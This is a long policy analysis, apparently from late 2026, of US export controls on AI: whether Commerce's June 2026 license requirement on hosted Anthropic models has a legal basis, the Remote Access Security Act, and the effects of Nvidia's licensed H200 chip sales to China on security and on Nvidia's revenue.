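OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company opened GPT-5.6 the next day to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected a staggered release, but it did not expect that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI used milder language, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It accepted the limits as a short-term step and said this kind of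 process should not "become the long-term default."

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that the model would go on general sale two days later. A source described this as the administration's green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies," according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

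That accurately describes the executive order. But OpenAI had just watched its competitor Anthropic lose its best models within hours of turning down a request from the same administration, so it had good reason to agree. OpenAI's customers fared better than Anthropic's because a delayed launch didn't take away a tool they already relied on.

### The threat since July

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler answered that the agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model, and that developers now know it can use them against any developer that doesn't follow the process in the June order. HSF Kramer had already warned clients that, for this reason, staying out of the voluntary reviews carried a significant risk.

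The remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in November 2026 applies to advanced chips and servers, not to hosted models. But BIS can still restrict a model by private letter, as it did in June. Developers have no published threshold for when it might do so, and the tests that the executive order calls for are classified.

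## Is using a hosted AI model an export in law?

Using a hosted AI model is probably not an export under the regulations in force in December 2026, although no court has ruled on this. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This treated a foreign person who typed a question into a website as the recipient of an export. Commerce had expanded laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover "the mere usage" of AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

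An export normally involves an item that crosses a border, or know-how that one person reveals to another. When a customer uses a hosted model, it is unclear what would be exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three candidates: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The government's case is strongest for the weights and weakest for access alone.

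### Weights and the short life of 4E091

A company that copies its model weights to a server in Japan has sent them abroad, even if nobody there reads the file. If the company lets a foreign engineer in California open the file, it has probably made a deemed export.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Reaching that number would take 10,000 H200 chips almost four months at their full 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second each, and longer in practice because chips often wait for data. The classification excluded weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, which a license requirement can do little to control once they are on thousands of computers.

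Morrison Foerster reports that the classification stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026. It was therefore still there when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, although several commentators treated it as already gone. To use it, Commerce would have had to break BIS's May 2025 promise not to enforce the rule, and the classification would have covered only the weights. Now that BIS has removed it, weights presumably fall into EAR99, the class for unlisted items, which seldom need a license.

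The removal may also have reopened the question of whether weights are technology or *object code*, the form of a program that a machine runs. The letter E in 4E091 marked them as technology, but they resemble object code because they are numbers that a computer processes and people can't read. This matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and human-readable source code, but not object code. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable both treat weights as technology, which seems the better view, since whoever has the weights has nearly everything needed to reproduce the model.

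A control on weights would hardly have affected Fable's customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly affect employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and over time it would make foreign experts harder to recruit. Commerce could reduce the damage by licensing a company's staff as a group, and in late June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. A control on weights protects against their theft and transfer, but it would not prevent a stranger from getting a hosted model to write an attack.

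### Can an answer be an export?

Rozenshtein's argument about outputs starts from the definition of "technology" in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so if a model explains to a user in another country how to build one, the answer may be controlled technology. An American engineer who emailed the same explanation would need to check whether it required a license, and it is hard to see why the company running the model should be exempt because a machine wrote the text.

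This theory makes it easy to show that the user received something, because the user plainly received the answer. It also fits the government's stated fear that Fable would help people attack computer systems.

Commerce's letter, however, required a license for the two models by name, without specifying any outputs or any controlled items that the outputs might help someone build. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. A license requirement for every conversation therefore depends on answers the model has not yet given, but BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

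Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Even some of the answers that alarmed officials might not have needed a license, because the EAR generally does not cover information that is already public, and the controls on hacking know-how exempt exchanges meant to report and fix software flaws.

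### Why use is the hardest case

Commerce defined the forbidden export as sending or taking the models out of the United States, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the country. Neither describes what happens when a customer uses Fable.

A *release* has to reveal technology or source code. It can happen when a foreign person inspects an item closely enough to learn how it works, or when someone passes on the know-how in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough to count as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user sees even less, because the user sends a prompt and gets back a reply without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

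When the user is abroad, the government doesn't need to prove a release if it can show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country. But the model stays on the server, and only its answer is sent to the user. The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 had treated rented computing power as a service outside the export rules, and cloud companies have based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

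A government lawyer could answer that those opinions concerned customers who rent computers to run their own programs, whereas Anthropic also supplies the program. A Fable customer does benefit from American know-how that a customer renting only chips does not get, but the customer can benefit from it without learning it. Similarly, a foreign patient whose scan goes through an American hospital's software benefits from the software without receiving it.

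BIS's later conduct also suggests caution about this theory. When it restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, it required a license to ship the chips to a data center and did not declare that using them over the internet was an export.

### The distillation argument

The government's best reply is that using a model can gradually transfer its abilities to the user. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The rival can then do some of the same things, even though its developer never sees the original weights. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way, so it would struggle to argue in court that the danger isn't real.

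Officials may have been worried about distillation in June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group with access to Mythos would copy it. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work backward, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make providing a chatbot a release.

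The comparison is helpful but limited. The exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending a controlled program abroad is an export even if nobody can read it. Anthropic says distillation has already happened, so it may also be more practical than reverse engineering.

Still, distillation is a better reason for changing the law than for reading the present law broadly. It takes a great many questions, so it could justify a license requirement for bulk access or for named Chinese developers. It gives little reason to require a license for a Canadian programmer who asks for help with a contract. A distilled model is also a new set of weights that imitates the old one, so even a successful copier has not received the item Commerce named in its letter.

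### The two provisions in the letter

Commerce relied on one section each of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the EAR, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item, even one that isn't on a control list, because of the risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so every foreign account carries some risk. But that officer could as easily pose as an American, and the argument would let BIS use a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict almost any product sold online.

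The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a better fit for a new kind of technology. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and expressly allows it to do so by informing a person that a license is required, as Commerce did. But the government must first identify those technologies through a process that involves several departments and public comment. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has confirmed that the June letter did not go through interagency review. Unless the government had already identified such models through an earlier process, this looks like a serious gap in the letter's legal basis.

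That process would also have made officials consider what foreign developers could already do. Hoefer describes two tests for deciding which models to control. Officials can control only models that add to what an adversary could do with existing tools, or they can control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defense, that other public models found the same flaws, works only under the first test. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But the second test could cover nearly every frontier model, and Hoefer warns that agencies may drift toward it simply because it is easier to administer.

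Both provisions determine when BIS may require a license for an export, but neither changes the meaning of "export." If using a hosted model isn't an export, BIS can't rely on them to require a license for it.

Other powers would avoid that problem but are poorly suited to the June order. BIS can restrict services that Americans knowingly provide to the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, whether or not anything is exported. It could therefore stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military intelligence agency, but not from serving a bank in Paris. The Treasury can go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this law exempts "informational materials" from control and gives the Treasury no direct equivalent of the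 is-informed letter.

### Published software and free speech

Software that a company has made widely available to the public is outside the EAR under § 734.7. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since anyone could sign up for Fable. The exclusion would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

The argument is awkward even for Fable. Anthropic let the public use the model but kept the weights secret, so it made a service available. Anthropic would also have trouble arguing both that customers received no part of the model and that it had published the model to them. The exception fits open-weight models much better, because their developers give the public a copy.

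The constitutional argument is that a model's answers are speech and the government cannot make a company get permission before speaking. Courts came close to deciding a similar question in the 1990s, when the United States required licenses to export encryption software. In 1999, an appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled.

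The government would argue that it was restricting a tool that can break into computers, regardless of the words the tool produces. That argument is reasonable for controls on model weights. It is much less convincing if the government adopts Rozenshtein's theory and requires licenses for particular answers, because officials would then be deciding which explanations a company may give to foreigners. Rozenshtein's theory therefore raises the most serious free-speech problem, even though it best explains what was exported.

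### Legion Legaltech v. United States

A court might have addressed some of this if Anthropic's models had stayed offline longer. On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting documents and managing legal cases, sued in federal court in Washington. It had been building Fable into its products with help from developers working in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

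Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other statutes allow, and that no existing classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes the complaint). The second claim was probably right, since even 4E091 covered only weights. But it would not have won the case alone, because BIS can send a letter requiring a license for an unlisted item. Legion also claimed that Fable was protected informational material, an argument that matters mainly if the government relies on its sanctions powers.

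Legion faced a further obstacle because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies. The company had to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable. The meaning of "export" was a promising issue because Commerce may have no power to require a license for something that isn't an export.

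Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls and access returned, according to a notice from its own law firm, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The dismissal set no precedent. A future suit could end the same way, since the government can end a case by withdrawing the letter. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill also has reasons to negotiate instead of suing.

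### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress could settle much of the question by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. The House passed a bill to do this on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower bill in December 2025. Lawmakers wrote both bills with rented chips in mind, but the bills' definitions would affect hosted models very differently. The table compares the House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, with the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

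| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item, including inside the US | Outside the US |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure |
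| What Commerce must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

Under the House bill, Commerce could very likely repeat the June order with a stronger legal basis, because a model on a server is an item, a customer reaches it through a network connection, and Legion's Canadian developers are foreign persons. The Commerce Secretary would have to find that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but the committees would have no veto.

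The Senate bill would not support such an order. It uses a standard definition of cloud infrastructure, in which customers rent processors and storage to run their own software, whereas someone who asks Fable a question is using Anthropic's software. The bill also does not cover users from friendly countries. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the Senate's definition too narrow and recommends expanding it. If senators expanded it to include finished software services, Commerce could restrict Chinese users' access to hosted models without cutting off Canadian users.

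Rozenshtein infers from the House vote that current law doesn't cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no need to act. The vote is some evidence of that, but lawmakers also pass bills to remove doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. A court would probably give more weight to the existing statute's wording than to a bill that has not become law.

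The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and as of early December 2026 the Senate does not appear to have voted on either version. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

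## How do officials weigh security against sales, and why was Nvidia let back into China?

The Trump administration let Nvidia back into China because it concluded that controlled sales would strengthen the American chip industry without giving China the best chips. Trade diplomacy also played a part. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government would collect 25 percent of the sales. US officials then approved far more chips than China has let in, and by November 17, 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

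### What must officials consider?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets officials restrict exports if they would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or if restricting them would significantly further US foreign policy. Officials should do so "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary, according to US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019). According to the act, controls that the United States applies alone are also generally less effective on goods widely available from other countries. Economic harm is therefore a reason to restrict less, but raising money is not among the act's reasons for restricting exports.

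These instructions leave officials with wide discretion. Congress used the same words about the economy in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and neither that law nor ECRA gives a method for comparing a security risk with lost sales. Officials don't have to publish their reasoning, and ECRA exempts most of their decisions from ordinary court review. ECRA does, however, require the licensing process to provide for refusing an export that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base.

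In December 2025, Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide by January 15, 2026 the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision. The rule carrying out the decision took effect that day. In its published explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the change would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, but it did not estimate the effect on China's military or the US economy.

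### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 percent of the H200's, but its memory is nearly as fast, which makes it useful for running trained models.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In interviews that July, Lutnick explained the decision by saying that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and that the sales were part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

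In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement was worth little, since Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

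On December 8, 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, which the government had treated as a supercomputer risk eight months earlier. Chinese companies also had fewer substitutes for the H200. Huawei's best processors already exceeded the H20 in raw computing power, but Chinese chips have yet to match the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On ECRA's point about foreign availability, the case for controlling the H200 was therefore stronger than the case for controlling the H20.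 Officials published nothing to suggest that the military risk had fallen between April and December, so the trade talks and Huang's success in persuading Trump better explain the change.

### The conditions and the 25 percent

To get case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a sale must meet these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
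| Availability | The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule |
| Volume | Total shipments to China and Macau are no more than 50 percent of shipments for use in the United States |
| American supply | Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory checks a sample of its own choosing from each shipment |
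| Buyer | The buyer screens its customers and blocks unauthorized remote use, and the sale breaks no rule on military users |

The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume cap applies to each product separately and seems to count past shipments. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, even if Americans had since switched to newer chips. The laboratory test confirms only what a chip can do. To verify who will use it, BIS relies heavily on the Chinese buyer to police its own customers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that buyers also had to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research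 institute.

The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, even though the chips are bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. The chips therefore go first to the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff and the laboratory tests them, and then to China.

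Trump imposed the tariff in the same week as the rule, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

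### How many H200s reached China?

BIS approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Sellers had asked to export 3.4 million. These figures come from license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The overall total includes AMD's chips, so the number of Nvidia H200s is lower. BIS approved at least three more Chinese buyers by mid-July.

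Shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started late. On February 24, David Peters, who heads export enforcement at Commerce, told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In May, Reuters found that about ten Chinese companies had approval but none had received chips. On July 14, Kessler said shipments had begun but were "very few," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

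Then sales rose quickly. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper products, which include the H200, for the quarter to October 25. Reuters had put the price at roughly $27,000 a chip, a figure Nair (2026) repeats in *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill*. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of what BIS had approved by May. The official statements from February and July are consistent with this, since most of the sales came after them.

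Fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had each received about that many, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland.

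Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of them as sold, some may have arrived without licenses, or the sources may have overstated the number. The number of H200s exported to China and Hong Kong could therefore be from about 90,000 to more than 600,000.

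Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether it would start again. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced a restart.

### The case for selling

Supporters argue first that Chinese sales pay for American research. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Chip design has high fixed costs, so each additional market helps pay for the next generation of chips. But the $2.4 billion was only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter, so the company would hardly have had to cut research without it. The potential market is much larger. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth about $54 billion, in early 2026. The funding argument is therefore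 weak unless Beijing opens the market.

The second argument is that if Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, their tools and habits will continue to favor American hardware. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Kessler had something like this argument in mind when he said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)).

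FDD analyst Jack Burnham replies that China is buying time, using American chips to relieve its leading companies until Chinese chips are good enough. Nvidia can also keep customers on CUDA, its software platform, by selling them weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that meets the export rules. The orders support the claim that Chinese companies want Nvidia's software, but they also suggest that the United States doesn't need to sell the H200 to keep them using it.

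The third argument is that each H200 sold takes a sale from Huawei, leaving Chinese chipmakers with less money and experience. White House adviser David Sacks promoted this argument, but by January he was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting the US strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

Beijing can prevent this effect by limiting how many chips it admits. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running the models. Chinese companies would then get American chips for the work where they help most, while Huawei kept much of its market. Supporters of sales can answer that a ban would give Huawei the whole market. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export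 Controls and China* notes that self-reliance was already Chinese policy, so selling chips may not change China's plans much.

### The case against selling

Opponents believe China has good engineers and enough data but too little computing power. Mast told a January hearing that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Moolenaar warned of "potentially millions of chips" that were generations ahead of what China could make.

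Prices support the claim of a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Even the shipments that Kessler called very small could matter. Ten thousand H200s running for about 12 days could supply all the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

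Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer who defends the sales in CSIS's *Export Controls*, points out that China's government does not see getting H200s as a security advantage. Its refusal to let in hundreds of thousands of them is good evidence for that. But the refusal doesn't show that the chips would be of little use, because a government can accept a shortage now to build its own industry.

A second objection is that chips sold to civilian companies can serve the military. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That designation mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not forbid chip sales. Mast argues that Congress should review the sale of advanced chips to adversaries as it reviews arms sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). His committee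 also suspects, but has not found, that Nvidia proposed to sell through smuggling fronts.

Huang argued in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Kessler relies on the license conditions and says that BIS screened buyers and refused some orders. Both arguments address the risk of a military data center using H200s better than the risk of a civilian company training a model on its own chips and later supplying it to the army. Customer screening might not catch the civilian company, because no outside user has access to the chips. Burnham says only that the military may use the chips, and he cites no case in which it has used licensed ones.

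The last objection is that chips made for China leave fewer for Americans. Howell rejects it because Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, uses a more advanced manufacturing process, different packaging and newer memory, so the company can't simply switch H200 production to Rubin. He adds that the 25 percent tariff gives Nvidia a reason to serve American buyers first.

His comparison leaves out Blackwell, the generation between the two. TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a process closely related to the H200's, so Blackwell and the H200 can compete for factory capacity. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in early 2026, and selling those to China would not use any new capacity. But filling the 2 million orders would have required much more production, and the rule's conditions on American supply would matter for those additional chips.

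### Does the 25 percent put a price on security?

Critics of the revenue share argue that a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous sale safe, and that the government has no security reason to charge for a harmless one. The Congressional Research Service reports that former US officials object to trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and say the United States used to refuse when China tried to negotiate on those terms. Representative Gregory Meeks said in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip."

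The contradiction is only partial, because many risks are neither harmless nor intolerable. Governments tax pollution for this reason, and the tax both reduces pollution and pays for some of the damage. A charge on chips could likewise reduce sales and pay for inspections, while BIS continued to block sales to dangerous buyers.

But a pollution tax is supposed to reflect the harm, and nobody has published an estimate of harm behind either 15 or 25 percent. Trump described the 15 percent figure as the result of haggling. The government also earns more when it approves more sales, but the sums are too small to give it much reason to approve them. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion in sales would have produced $600 million, a tiny share of federal revenue. The greater damage is probably to US credibility, since China and other governments now have reason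 to treat the next security restriction as an opening offer.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for goods being exported. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), it rejected a harbor charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbor, and so was not the user fee the government claimed.

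The 15 percent arrangement looked a lot like such a tax, because the government took a percentage of export revenue and provided no service in return. The government's best defense was probably that Nvidia could send H20s from Taiwan to China without their entering any state, so they might not count as "exported from any State." ECRA also forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. Officials could have called the payment voluntary, but Trump had publicly described it as the price of his approval.

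The government has a better legal argument for the 25 percent tariff. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and Nvidia owes the tariff when the chips arrive, whether or not they leave again. But a court that looked past the label, as the Supreme Court did in *U.S. Shoe*, would find that the chips enter the country mainly because BIS won't readily license them by another route. The tariff also exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls largely on chips bound for export. And it is strange to justify the tariff by the threat from imports when the government requires these chips to be imported.

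No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Nvidia pays the tariff and could challenge it, but a challenge while it was shipping H200s would have risked the licenses it had lobbied for. It has less to lose now that the shipments have stopped, although it still needs the same officials to approve its sales to other countries.

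## What do the controls cost companies and their shareholders?

The controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but its other sales have grown so fast that China now matters much less to its results. The same rules can do more harm to a company that depends more on Chinese customers or has less demand elsewhere.

A control can reduce a company's sales, force it to write off inventory, add licensing expenses and delays, and make its shares worth less because the government could suddenly close a market. These costs overlap. Suppose a chip cost $4,000 to make and would have sold for $10,000. If a new rule makes it unsellable, the company writes off $4,000 and misses $6,000 of profit, for a total loss of $10,000. Adding the write-off to the full lost sale would count the $4,000 twice. Share prices often fall because investors expect these same losses, so adding that fall to the total would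 also double-count.

### The H20 write-off

The US government began requiring a license for H20 sales to China on April 9, 2025, and Nvidia had few other buyers for the chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

The charge was about 10 percent of the quarter's $44.1 billion in revenue. It cut Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from about 71 percent to 60.5 percent.

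Nvidia recovered little of the money. In the following quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025). Licenses granted in August 2025 brought in only about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report.

### How much does China matter to Nvidia now?

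China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen by more than half since fiscal 2024. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the half-year figure comes from a later Nvidia quarterly report. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Period | Total revenue | Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20.2% |
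| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19.2% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9.1% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7.0% |

Nvidia recalculated its earlier revenue by country when it switched from using customers' billing addresses to using their headquarters. The change raised China's total for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. The additional $7.9 billion came from Chinese companies that Nvidia had billed elsewhere.

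The headquarters figures still include far more than AI chips sent to China. In the quarter to July 2026, customers headquartered in China bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products. But shipments to China of Hopper data center products, which include the H200, were less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or under $890 million, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Nvidia doesn't break down the rest, which could include graphics cards and products that Chinese companies use or resell abroad.

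Sales of data center chips are a better measure of what the controls put at risk. Without the April 2025 restriction, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s that quarter, or 15 percent of the revenue it would have had. In the quarter to October 2026, its licensed Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue.

Without those sales, Nvidia's revenue would still have been $113.4 billion, about twice what it was a year earlier. It would also have exceeded the company's forecast of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, which assumed no sales of data center computing products to China.

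Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, for the quarter to January 2027 and again assumes no such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That margin is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed China sales in the previous quarter.

Nvidia's potential market in China is larger. Chief executive Jensen Huang put it at about $50 billion a year in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. That was 22 percent of Nvidia's annualized revenue at the time (the latest quarter multiplied by four). A year later, $50 billion was 11 percent of annualized revenue, although Chinese demand may also have grown since then.

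### AMD and Applied Materials

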